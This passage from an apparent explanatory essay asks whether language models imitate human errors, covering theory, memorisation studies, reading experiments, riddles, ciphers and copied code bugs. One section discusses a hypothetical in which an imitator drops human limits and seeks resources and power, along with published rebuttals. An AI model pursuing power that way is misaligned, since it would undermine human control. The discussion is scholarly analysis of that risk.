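The sum just after the equals sign is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable they are. No model can reduce it. The last sum is a penalty for any mismatch between the model and the data. It can't be negative, because $\ln z$ is never greater than $z - 1$, and equals it only when $z = 1$. Flipping the sign of the penalty and adding up over the outputs that occur in the data gives

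$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right) = \sum_x q(x)-\sum_x p(x) \le 0$$

The penalty is therefore zero only when $q(x) = p(x)$ for every output. An ideal predictor matches the data exactly, including its errors, and text sampled from it at temperature 1 contains errors as often as the training text. Lowering the temperature after training can remove some of these errors.

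Real models don't reach this minimum, which Kalai and colleagues say would take a prohibitive amount of data. They also show why a model's overall rates tend to be accurate anyway. Suppose the outputs to which a model assigns high probability make up 90% of the data, but the model gives them only 80% of its total probability. Scaling up all those probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss, and this change is simple enough for training to find. By the same reasoning, a model that made too few typos overall could lower its loss by making all of them slightly more probable.

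### Predicting an error takes knowledge of the target

Suppose a text begins "We sailed round the", and the next word is "archipelgo". A model that only counted strings would probably give this a probability of zero, since nobody may have typed it after those words before. A better predictor would consider what the writer might intend and how it might go wrong:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{intentions}} P(\text{intention} \mid \text{context})\;P(\text{output} \mid \text{intention, context})$$

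If there is a 2% chance that the writer means "archipelago" and a 0.5% chance of dropping that letter, the misspelling has a probability of 0.01%. A reader doing noisy-channel inference uses the same two probabilities to infer the intended word from the misspelling, whereas the predictor uses them to get from possible intended words to what might appear on the page.

The formula holds for the data regardless of how the model works internally. For a typo as common as "teh", a model could learn its frequency directly without ever connecting it to "the". Inferring the target helps most with errors that are rare or new.

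Knowing who is writing also helps a model predict the text. Suppose nine in ten writers are careful and get 1% of their words wrong, while the rest are careless and get 20% wrong. Before seeing any text, a model should expect an error rate of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029, or 2.9%.

Now suppose the first ten words contain three errors. If errors are independent, a careful writer has a probability of $0.01^3 \times 0.99^7 \approx 0.00000093$ of producing that pattern, and a careless writer has a probability of $0.2^3 \times 0.8^7 \approx 0.0017$. Careless writers are rarer, but this hardly matters when the pattern is about 1,800 times more likely to come from one of them:

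$$P(\text{careless} \mid \text{three errors}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.0017}{0.1 \times 0.0017 + 0.9 \times 0.00000093} \approx 0.995$$

The expected error rate for the next word is now about 20%.

| Text so far | Chance that the writer is careless | Expected error rate for the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 2.9% |
| Ten words, no errors | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Ten words, one error | 25% | 5.7% |
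| Ten words, two errors | 89% | 17.9% |
| Ten words, three errors | 99.5% | 19.9% |

This model makes an error in every fifth word because it has inferred that the writer is careless. The errors don't show that it can't spell, since it still gives correct words 80% of the probability and would go back to making few errors if it were given a context without any.

When the model generates text, its own errors become part of the context, so a document that happens to start with many errors will tend to have many later too. Over many long documents sampled at temperature 1, about one in ten would read like a careless writer's work, and the overall error rate would stay at 2.9%.

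Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to do something very close to this calculation. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained transformers on sequences of balls drawn from urns. Each urn had its own mix of balls, much as each writer has an error rate. When there were few urns, the transformers' predictions came to match a Bayesian calculation that weighs each urn from training by how well it explains the balls drawn so far. With many urns, the predictions matched a calculation that allows for any possible mix, including mixes that never appeared in training.

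### Is predicting people harder than being one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that learning from human writing doesn't limit a model to human ability. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list could pick the primes first and multiply them, which is easy. To predict the list from left to right, a model has to work out the primes from their product, which is extremely hard when the numbers are large. Likewise, a model has to predict experimental results that the scientist writing them up only had to report.

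Yudkowsky argues that people make slips without effort, but a model must know a person's habits and what they were trying to do to predict which slip they will make. He compares the model to an actress who can play a character's mistakes without being equally prone to them.

Prediction and writing seem to be different skills. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in web text. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, and even a small model with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) beat every one of them. Several hours of practice didn't help much. Part of the gap came from the awkward way software divides text into tokens, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

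But these models were much worse than people at many other things. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model could be better than people at predicting the next token and still be bad at planning. It also suggests that the models may have predicted better partly because they stored more general knowledge.

Yudkowsky's argument is about what training rewards, and training can reward an ability without producing it. Lists of primes are rare, so learning to factor large numbers would barely lower the loss, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect models to learn it. Critics also objected to the comparison between predicting people and being one. They argued that human brains predict too, and that predicting everything a person will see and hear would be as hard as predicting the internet, but people don't need to do it very well. Yudkowsky replied that his point was only that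 the loss keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human level.

The argument seems right in this narrower form, but entropy limits what a model can gain. If the typist's slips are truly random, even the best possible predictor can do no better than give "teh" a 5% chance each time.

### What limited data and memory change

An ideal predictor would match the exact frequencies of what follows every context, but a real model has limited data and capacity, so what it learns also depends on which patterns are easy to learn.

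Random errors take up a lot of a model's capacity. The rule for addition is the same size however many sums it covers, but a model has to store each random wrong answer separately because nothing in the sum predicts it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 bits per parameter in its small transformers. Adding two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999 has about 8,000 possible answers, so a random wrong one takes about 13 bits, or somewhere between 4 and 17 parameters. A model can easily store a few thousand such errors. Morris and colleagues found that when the data outgrow a model's capacity, it memorises less and starts to generalise.

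Early experiments on image recognition showed that networks can memorise errors but often learn something simpler first. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced all the labels in a set of images with random ones. Standard networks learned the random labels perfectly, taking only slightly longer than with the true labels, but did no better than chance on new images. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. Adding examples also slowed training much more when the data were noisy, because the networks had to memorise each new piece of noise.

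Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, got over 90% accuracy on handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one. The network didn't need to reject the errors to do this. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, the right label makes up about 10.9% of the total and each wrong one about 9.9%. A network that matched these frequencies perfectly would get nearly every digit right if it always chose the most probable label, but only about 11% right if it sampled at temperature 1.

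#### Rules and exceptions inside the network

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums, 5% of which had random wrong answers, and examined how it predicted the first digit of each answer. After 4,000 training steps it got nearly all the mislabelled sums right, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. At about step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced them almost perfectly while still getting new sums right.

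When the researchers read off the network's provisional answer partway through its calculation, it was still correct for about half the mislabelled sums, but the last layer replaced it with the memorised error. In a second task, the network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Removing information about the mentor's identity made the network worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, even though it could in principle have stored them without working out who the mentor was.

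Wurgaft and colleagues explain this kind of sequence as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The trade-off favours a simple general solution early in training. Memorising is more complex but fits the training data better, and this advantage grows with training until it outweighs the extra complexity.

Networks sometimes learn wrong answers faster than right ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a slight difference of this kind early in training, both in simple networks trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 and in networks trained on handwritten digits. They used the whole dataset for every update, and suggest that each wrong label can then have a larger effect on the network than each right one. Even so, the networks learned the rule. With 80% of the training answers wrong, Liu and Lu could remove most of what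 a network had memorised and get nearly perfect answers to new sums.

Human errors are also less random than the ones researchers usually insert. According to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), networks memorise real labelling mistakes more easily than artificial ones, because people tend to mislabel images that are ambiguous or misleading. Such mistakes follow a pattern that a network can learn.

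#### One right answer and one wrong one

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models copy errors. Krestnikov trained transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share against all the wrong solutions the error-generating program could have written.

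When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59% of comparisons, and models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters did so in roughly 55% to 57%. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the share stayed close to 50% at every size. When the false rule was made more common, so that 60% of the examples followed it, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons.

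These models favoured the truth over random errors, but not by much. Earlier measurements had suggested a far stronger preference because they compared the correct solution with only one wrong one. If a model divides its probability for errors among a dozen possibilities, the correct solution is much more likely than any one of them, even when the model doesn't favour correct solutions overall. For this reason, Krestnikov withdrew several conclusions from an earlier version of the work.

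Limited data can also add errors that no demonstrator made. Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained on error-free text should make errors, especially about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An imitator can therefore make more mistakes than its demonstrators on such facts, even though it can make fewer where a simple rule applies.

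### Could a model overshoot the people it imitates?

In 2019, David Krueger raised a more worrying possibility. People make plans, so a model trained to predict their decisions will probably learn something like planning, but it is unlikely to plan exactly as people do. People look only so far ahead and want only so much, and planning with these limits might be more complex to represent than planning without them. Training that favours simple explanations might therefore produce a model that lacks the limits and pursues a goal much further than any human would. It might, for instance, try to gain resources and power, because these are useful for almost any goal. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was.

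How plausible this is depends partly on the amount of data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner with human limits takes 10,000 more bits to describe than an ideal planner, but that including the limits improves predictions by 0.1 bits per decision. With 50,000 recorded decisions, the limits save only 5,000 bits, so a learner that minimises total description length would leave them out. With a million decisions, they save 100,000 bits, so the learner should include them. By this reasoning, a model overshoots when it has little data or when the limits rarely affect the recorded behaviour.

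Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*) that Krueger's scenario is implausible. A model capable enough to take over the world should also be capable enough to learn that people don't plan that way. Some recorded decisions may happen to be optimal, but the model has to fit all of its data. It would be odd if the simplest explanation were that people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few. People also couldn't build a dataset of only optimal decisions by accident, since they generally can't tell which decisions are optimal.

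Cohen and Hutter also think the argument confuses two kinds of competence. Someone who agonises over the wording of a paper for hours is planning well in the ordinary sense. An ideal planner might first take control of the world so that nothing could interfere with the paper. No human has done this, so training data full of hard-working people would count heavily against the ideal planner. Training would favour the human kind of planner even if only a small change inside the network separated it from the ideal one.

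This reply is strong for familiar situations, where the data contain plenty of evidence of human limits, but weaker for situations that no demonstrator has faced. Nobody has taken total control of humanity, but nobody has had the chance, so the records give little evidence of what people would do with one. A model in that position would have to extrapolate, and Krueger worries about how it would do so. Cohen and Hutter can still answer that human limits show up throughout the data, and that a new situation alone is no reason to expect a model to stop reproducing them.

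The available experiments mostly favour Cohen and Hutter, though none tests long-range planning. The chess program Maia predicted players best near the level it had learned from, which would be unlikely if it had greatly overshot that level. Krestnikov's work includes a more direct test of whether models drop errors that take more information to represent, using false rules that required a model to store between 1 and 64 numbers. If models tended to leave out the larger rules, the correct solution's share should have risen with the size of the rule. In the 86-million-parameter model, it instead fell from 55.6% with one number to 51.3% with 64. This is only modest evidence against Krueger, because the models hadn't fully learned the larger rules.

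By contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini behaved more like consistent, rational agents than like people in psychological decision tasks. These models are post-trained, so rewards for good answers could have produced this apparent overshoot. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance doesn't extend to such models. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues describe all leading language models as systems trained to maximise rewards while staying close to a base model that only predicts. They argue that this closeness is not a reliable safeguard.

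## Do language models read past errors in their input as people do?

Predicting a misspelling requires the same knowledge as working out the intended word, so imitation training could teach a model to interpret flawed text much as people do, even if no one planned it. Researchers have tested this by giving models the kinds of sentences that psychologists wrote for experiments on people.

### The candle sentence

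Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They gave both chatbots sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked whether the daughter received anything. The table compares the chatbots' nonliteral readings with the human results from 2013.

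| | Missing "to" | Extra "to" | Plausible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | about 40% | close to 0% |
| ChatGPT | 92% | 56% | 3% |
| Vicuna | 54% | 47% | 37% |

ChatGPT read 74% of the implausible sentences nonliterally. Like people, it did so more often when a word seemed to be missing than when one seemed to be extra, but it corrected sentences far more often than people do. Vicuna's difference between the two kinds of sentence could be due to chance. Vicuna also misread more than a third of the plausible sentences, so it may simply have understood the sentences poorly.

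ChatGPT's training data might have included text about the 2013 experiment. Cai and colleagues repeated their analysis without the example sentences printed in the original paper and got the same pattern, which makes this explanation less likely. Another possible explanation is that "to the candle" explicitly marks the candle as the recipient, while the version without "to" shows this by word order alone. A model that relied more on such markers than on word order would show the same difference without estimating how likely each slip was.

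ChatGPT also read past factual errors. Cai and colleagues asked it questions such as which comic strip features Snoopy, a black and white cat (Snoopy is a dog), and told it to say "wrong" if a question contained an error. It reported only 13% of errors like this one, and 17% when the wrong word was further in meaning from the right one, such as "mouse" instead of "dog". People often miss these errors too.

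### Reading while doing arithmetic

People rely more on plausibility when they have something else to do at the same time. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in seven models by inserting sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". They compared three conditions:

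- **Single task:** the model reads an ordinary sentence and answers a question about it.
- **Noisy single task:** the sentence contains sums, but the model ignores them.
- **Dual task:** the model solves the sums and also answers the question.

If a model relies on plausibility, it will do worse on "The cocktail blended the bartender" than on the plausible version. Emura and Sugawara therefore measured the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences. In a small human experiment, the gap was 0.025 in the single task, 0.035 in the noisy single task and 0.064 in the dual task. These figures come from the 14 of 33 recruits who passed the screening, a sample Emura and Sugawara considered too small for statistical tests.

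Three of the models behaved somewhat like this. For four of the six sentence types, GPT-4o did worse on implausible sentences in the dual task than in the other conditions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar but slight shift and still answered nearly everything correctly. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3) relied on plausibility whenever sums appeared in the sentence, whether or not they had to solve them.

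Emura and Sugawara conclude that limited resources push some models towards the human strategy. Their results show that a second task can make a model rely more on plausibility, but are weaker evidence of noisy-channel inference, which also requires taking into account how the sentence might have gone wrong.

GPT-4o's mistakes are a reason to doubt that it reads past errors as people do. It often misread passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. People in the 2013 experiment seldom did this, because it requires assuming that the writer made two slips. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the order of the main words (bartender, blend, cocktail) and neglected "was" and "by". This looks more like the quick, rough processing that the good-enough account describes. Emura and Sugawara take no position on which mechanism is responsible.

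Emura and Sugawara also excluded sentences like the one about the candle because the models failed to reach 80% accuracy on them even without arithmetic. The noisy-channel account's best-known prediction is about sentences of this type.

The four models affected by the mere presence of sums may fit the noisy-channel account better than the three affected by solving them. A sentence full of stray digits is visibly corrupted, and people interpret sentences nonliterally more often when they have reason to expect errors. But the digits could also have confused these models, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

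### Where models are more literal than people

Most people misread "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" as a warning to take every head injury seriously. It literally means that any head injury, however trivial, can be ignored. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, found that people gave the literal answer to questions about such sentences 28% of the time, compared with 64% for OpenAI's o3 and 83% for GPT-5.

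The comparison is not quite fair to people, who saw each word for less than half a second, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer. The models could use the whole sentence throughout. The literal answer is also not obviously better. A doctor who writes this sentence almost certainly means that nobody should ignore a head injury. GPT-5 usually answered correctly about the sentence's literal meaning, but the human misreading is closer to what the doctor meant.

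Models had more trouble with "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Asked whether the man hunted the deer, people gave the expected answer, "no", 13% of the time. GPT-5 did so 32% of the time when set to think briefly, and improved by 55 percentage points when set to think at length. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that such sentences are hard because the reader has to discard a first interpretation, and a good memory doesn't help with that. The scoring is debatable, though, because the sentence doesn't rule out that the man was hunting the deer.

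Older models also did not share some human illusions. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, examined the probabilities that four models assigned to sentences. People tend to accept "More people have been to Russia than I have", but GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave sentences of this kind no higher probability than similar ones that people reject. The models' probabilities followed human judgements more closely for sentences with a misplaced "ever", such as "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear".

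A model that gives the Russia sentence a low probability might still understand someone who said it. In the noisy-channel formula, the literal sentence should have a low prior anyway. In their 2025 study of these sentences, Zhang and colleagues got the prior from language models and the possible corrections from people.

### What happens inside the network

A typo that looks minor to a reader can substantially change a model's input. A model may have a single token for "young" but receive "youneg" as two tokens, "you" and "neg". Neither token means anything like "young", so the model has to recover the word from them and their context.

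The models Tsuji and colleagues tested usually identified a word such as "cygnet" from a misspelt definition. To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers measured how strongly each neuron (a small unit inside the network) responded to definitions with typos. They compared this with its response to correct definitions, and to correct definitions split into as many tokens as the misspelt ones. The second comparison helped rule out neurons that merely respond to words in pieces. They labelled the 0.5% of neurons with the largest difference "typo neurons".

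Switching off these typo neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 model reduced its accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. But switching off the typo neurons also reduced accuracy on correctly spelt definitions, from 100% to 84%. They therefore seem to help process words and grammar in general, and to be especially active when a word is misspelt, rather than only correcting spelling.

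Gemma 2 had many typo neurons in its early layers, which assemble tokens into words, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. All of them also had typo neurons in the middle layers, which draw on the wider context. In the earlier of these middle layers, Gemma 2 had more active neurons when it recovered the right word than when it failed.

Tsuji and colleagues also examined attention heads, the components that bring in information from other tokens. The heads that responded most distinctively to typos spread their attention widely instead of concentrating it on a few tokens. They mattered less than the neurons, at least in the larger Gemma models, where switching them off did less damage than switching off randomly chosen heads.

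The method can't distinguish a neuron that repairs a typo from one that the typo disrupts, and the typos were random letters and digits, not slips that people tend to make. The results show that context helps a network recover a word. It remains unknown whether the network also represents how likely each slip is, as an error model would.

### Familiar riddles with the trick removed

A reader with a strong prior may correct something that was never wrong. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, the days add up without the trick, but a reader who expects the original may still answer that Friday is the horse.

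In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models with extended reasoning turned off. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. In 91% of their errors on the altered versions, they looked for a trick. The table gives results for three of the models and for 100 people. The last column shows the share of original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

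| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| People | 51% | 81% | not tested |

The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve an altered version. But memory did not make the error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but usually detected that the trick had been removed.

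The models' answers have some justification, because someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Friday and leave on Monday may well have misremembered the riddle and may want the answer about the horse. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence, that riddle-like questions in the training data nearly always need a trick. They reply that the models still fail to check whether this particular question needs one.

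Some of the alterations are also unlikely to be slips. One riddle describes something that speaks without a mouth, hears without ears and has no body, and the answer is an echo. The altered version describes something with a mouth, ears and a body, and the answer is a person. Turning one into the other by accident would take several slips that happened to make sense together.

The human results don't show that people resist a strong prior better than models do, because most participants didn't have one. Only 8 of their 600 answers came from someone who already knew the riddle, and those were excluded. A fairer comparison would use people who had heard the original riddles many times.

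*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures when it tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models scored nearly perfectly on the originals and much worse on the altered versions. Prompts asking for more structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap. The commercial models in this study date from May 2025 or earlier, and those in the riddle study are no longer the newest either, so neither result shows how well a current model would do on altered riddles if it reasoned at length.

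### Ciphers decoded into likelier sentences

Unlike altered riddles, a simple cipher leaves no doubt about what the asker meant. The rot-13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so every coded message has exactly one correct solution, and how plausible the decoded message sounds should make no difference to the answer.

It does make a difference if the model is even slightly unsure of its decoding. Suppose a message ends with "a bridge of their owl", and "own" is 10,000 times more probable than "owl" in that position. If the model has a 0.1% chance of mistaking the coded form of one word for that of the other, the odds in favour of "own" are

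$$10{,}000 \times \frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 10$$

The model should then choose "own" about 91% of the time, even though its decoding is 99.9% reliable. If the chance of a mistake were one in a million, it should choose "own" only about 1% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a strong prior can outweigh a nearly clear signal.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses this reasoning to predict where models will fail. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced one word in ordinary sentences with an unlikely word of similar spelling, then encoded the result. When decoding, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the original word more often than the unlikely word that had been encoded. GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own", "otters" into "others" and "beige responsibility"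 into "big responsibility".

Working step by step doesn't necessarily remove the effect. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that models writing out their reasoning still decoded ciphers more accurately when the answer was a probable sentence. They also generally did worse when the cipher shifted letters further, which suggests that errors build up over more steps and give the prior more influence on the answer.

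In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the cipher test on o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. It also tended to produce more reasoning when the answer was improbable. These results are two years old, so they can't establish how current models perform. McCoy and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by having the model run a decoding program, because the program's output doesn't depend on how plausible the sentence is.

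### Copying down someone else's mistakes

When a teacher uses a model to transcribe a pupil's work, the model has to copy the mistakes too. If it silently corrects them, the teacher may give full marks for an answer the pupil got wrong. *Embers of Autoregression* mentions an earlier experiment in which models often fixed typos in sentences they had to repeat exactly.

Telling a model not to correct anything reduces its transcription errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on images of documents containing deliberately damaged words. Instructing the models to transcribe everything exactly and fix nothing reduced the resulting errors by roughly 30% to 50%. For scrambled words, the error rate fell from 2.04% to 1.07% in one model and from 1.48% to 1.04% in the other.

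The instruction also made both models slightly less accurate on undamaged text, raising one model's error rate from 0.29% to 0.66%. Asking a model to preserve mistakes could therefore add more errors than it prevents in a document with very few mistakes.

*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a benchmark of university students' handwritten solutions in science and engineering, includes an instruction in its prompt to transcribe each mistake exactly as the student wrote it. This shows that the designers expected models to correct mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often models do so.

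The same prompt includes the original problem to help the model read messy handwriting, which is sensible because the problem narrows down what the student might have written. But a model that can solve the problem also has a stronger prior for the right answer, and may be more likely to read a badly written wrong answer as the right one.

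## When do language models repeat human mistakes, and when do they leave them out?

A model that transcribes a pupil's homework should keep the mistakes, but a programmer who asks a model for the next line of a program wants one that works. Code is a good place to look for copied errors because when someone corrects a mistake, the project's history keeps both the old line and the new one. The new line is usually what the programmer originally meant, so researchers can check which of the two a model writes.

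### Bugs that programmers later fixed

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real mistakes in Java programs. They gave the models the code before each faulty line and asked them to continue it. In one case, the programmer needed to step through two objects, `p1` and `p2`, but wrote `p1` both times, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

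On average, each model wrote 151 lines that were closer to the fix and 149 that were closer to the bug. The remaining 246 resembled neither. The even split is weak evidence because it comes from comparing text, without running the programs. A bug and its fix often differ by only a few characters, so a line that matches neither may be closer to one more or less by chance. Exact matches are better evidence. The last column of the table gives the rate of exact matches on ordinary lines of similar structure, mostly from the same files.

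| | Copied the fix | Copied the bug | Matched an ordinary line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 27.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9% | 16.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 10.8% | 29.9% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 10.4% | 7.7% | 26.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 6.2% | 3.3% | 18.5% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 5.7% | 4.9% | 15.6% |
| CodeGen 350M | 5.5% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

Guo and colleagues report that 44% of the buggy completions were identical to the historical bug, but their per-model counts give a figure closer to 40%. The share ranges from 15% for Gemma to 83% for GPT-4o. Six of the seven models copied the fix more often than the bug, though usually not by much.

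GPT-4 matched 30% of ordinary lines. On code with a history of bugs, it matched the fix in only 12% of cases, but it exactly matched either the fix or the original bug in 23%. It was therefore only somewhat worse at predicting what programmers had written there, but much worse at producing the correct line, because it divided its answers between the two versions.

Lowering the temperature gets rid of a rare typo like "teh", but it did not help with these bugs, and the split between correct and buggy lines stayed close to even at nearly every temperature from 0.1 to 1.6. Choosing the completion that most resembled the other models' completions gave about 51% correct. If the bugs were random slips, both methods should have removed many of them. Either the models tend to go wrong in the same places, or comparing text is too coarse a method to show an improvement.

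Defects4J also contains only lines that a programmer got wrong and nobody caught right away. These wrong lines probably look natural, so the results don't measure how often models introduce bugs in other code.

### Did the models just remember the bugs?

A model could copy a bug because the surrounding code misleads it as it misled the programmer, or because it memorised the faulty file. GPT-4o's results look a lot like memorisation. It exactly reproduced one of the two recorded versions for 55% of the bugs, but matched only 34% of ordinary lines. If it had seen only the projects, it should have done about equally well on both, so it may also have seen the benchmark.

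The evidence on whether other models memorised Defects4J is mixed. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) found 80% of it in The Stack, a widely used collection of training code. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the prompts of eight open models, reasoning that a model relying on memorised answers would do worse when the prompt changed. Performance dropped less on Defects4J than on other program-repair benchmarks, which they take as a sign of generalisation. Both findings could be right, since a model can have seen a file without relying on a word-for-word memory of it. Because the study tested only open models, it doesn't establish whether GPT-4o memorised Defects4J.

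Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in its training data. GPT-4o still wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones, but the share of buggy lines that exactly copied the original bug fell from 83% to 21%. It reproduced the fix exactly 212 times and the bug 117 times. Most of its exact copying probably came from memorization, and when it could rely less on memory, its exact reproductions favoured the correct line more clearly.

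In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) could check for memorisation more directly because they used small models trained largely on a public collection of code. They searched that collection for 16,899 one-line Java bugs and their fixes. They found neither the bug nor the fix in 67% of cases, only the fix in 14%, only the bug in 7%, and both in 13%. The models then wrote five continuations of the code that preceded each bug.

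The models wrote the bug more often than the fix in every group, even where the search had found neither version in the training data. They did so most often when the data contained only the bug, and having only the fix in the data helped surprisingly little. Memorization therefore seems to make bug-copying worse without fully explaining it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that models readily produce these bugs because the bugs were natural mistakes for a programmer to make and got past whatever testing and review the project had.

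The study's counting method may exaggerate the gap. It required an exact match, and fixes tend to be longer than bugs, which gives a model more chances to write something slightly different. If a model has a 90% chance of matching each token, it will reproduce a ten-token bug 35% of the time but a twelve-token fix only 28% of the time. A measure that averages over tokens gave a more favourable result. StarCoder2-7B preferred the fix on 57% of pairs where the search found neither version in the data, but preferred the bug on 56% of pairs where only the bug was found.

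Bugs also survive in training data after their authors have fixed them, because other people have copied the old file. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite an estimate by Jahanshahi and Mockus that 17% of the files in the same public collection are copies that have a newer version. About 17% of those newer versions fix a bug.

### Code that is already wrong

A programmer may also want help with code that already contains a mistake. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took half-written solutions to short programming problems and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus. CodeGen-2B, a small model of the time, completed 54.9% of the original solutions correctly but only 3.1% of the altered ones. It solved 9.3% of the problems when given the description and no partial solution, so it did better with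 no code than with flawed code.

A human helper would probably treat the minus as a slip, since the description explained what the program should do. CodeGen-2B could not go back and change it, which made the task harder, although later lines can often compensate for such an error. The result is also consistent with the model having inferred that the author was careless and continued the code as such an author would.

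CodeGen-2B is far behind current models, but newer models have a related problem when they write tests. A test is a short program that runs part of another program and checks the result. It should check what the code is meant to do, so a model testing faulty code has to work out what the programmer intended.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed models Java code with a check on its result and asked whether the check was right. The models rejected more of the correct checks when the code contained a planted fault. With the most informative prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of correct checks when the code was correct and 47% when it was faulty. In an updated version of the study, GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, accepted more of them in both cases, but its rate fell further, from 92% to 65%. Warning GPT-4o-mini that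 the code might contain bugs made little difference.

In one example, a method was supposed to return a very large number by default, but the faulty code returned −2. The model rejected the correct check on the grounds that the method should return −2, treating what the code did as evidence of what the programmer wanted. Because most code mostly works, this inference is usually reasonable, but it doesn't help find bugs.

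The models did better when they had other evidence of the programmer's intention, such as a descriptive name like `shouldFail`, which indicates what ought to happen regardless of what the code does. When the researchers replaced descriptive names in the tests with meaningless ones, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%.

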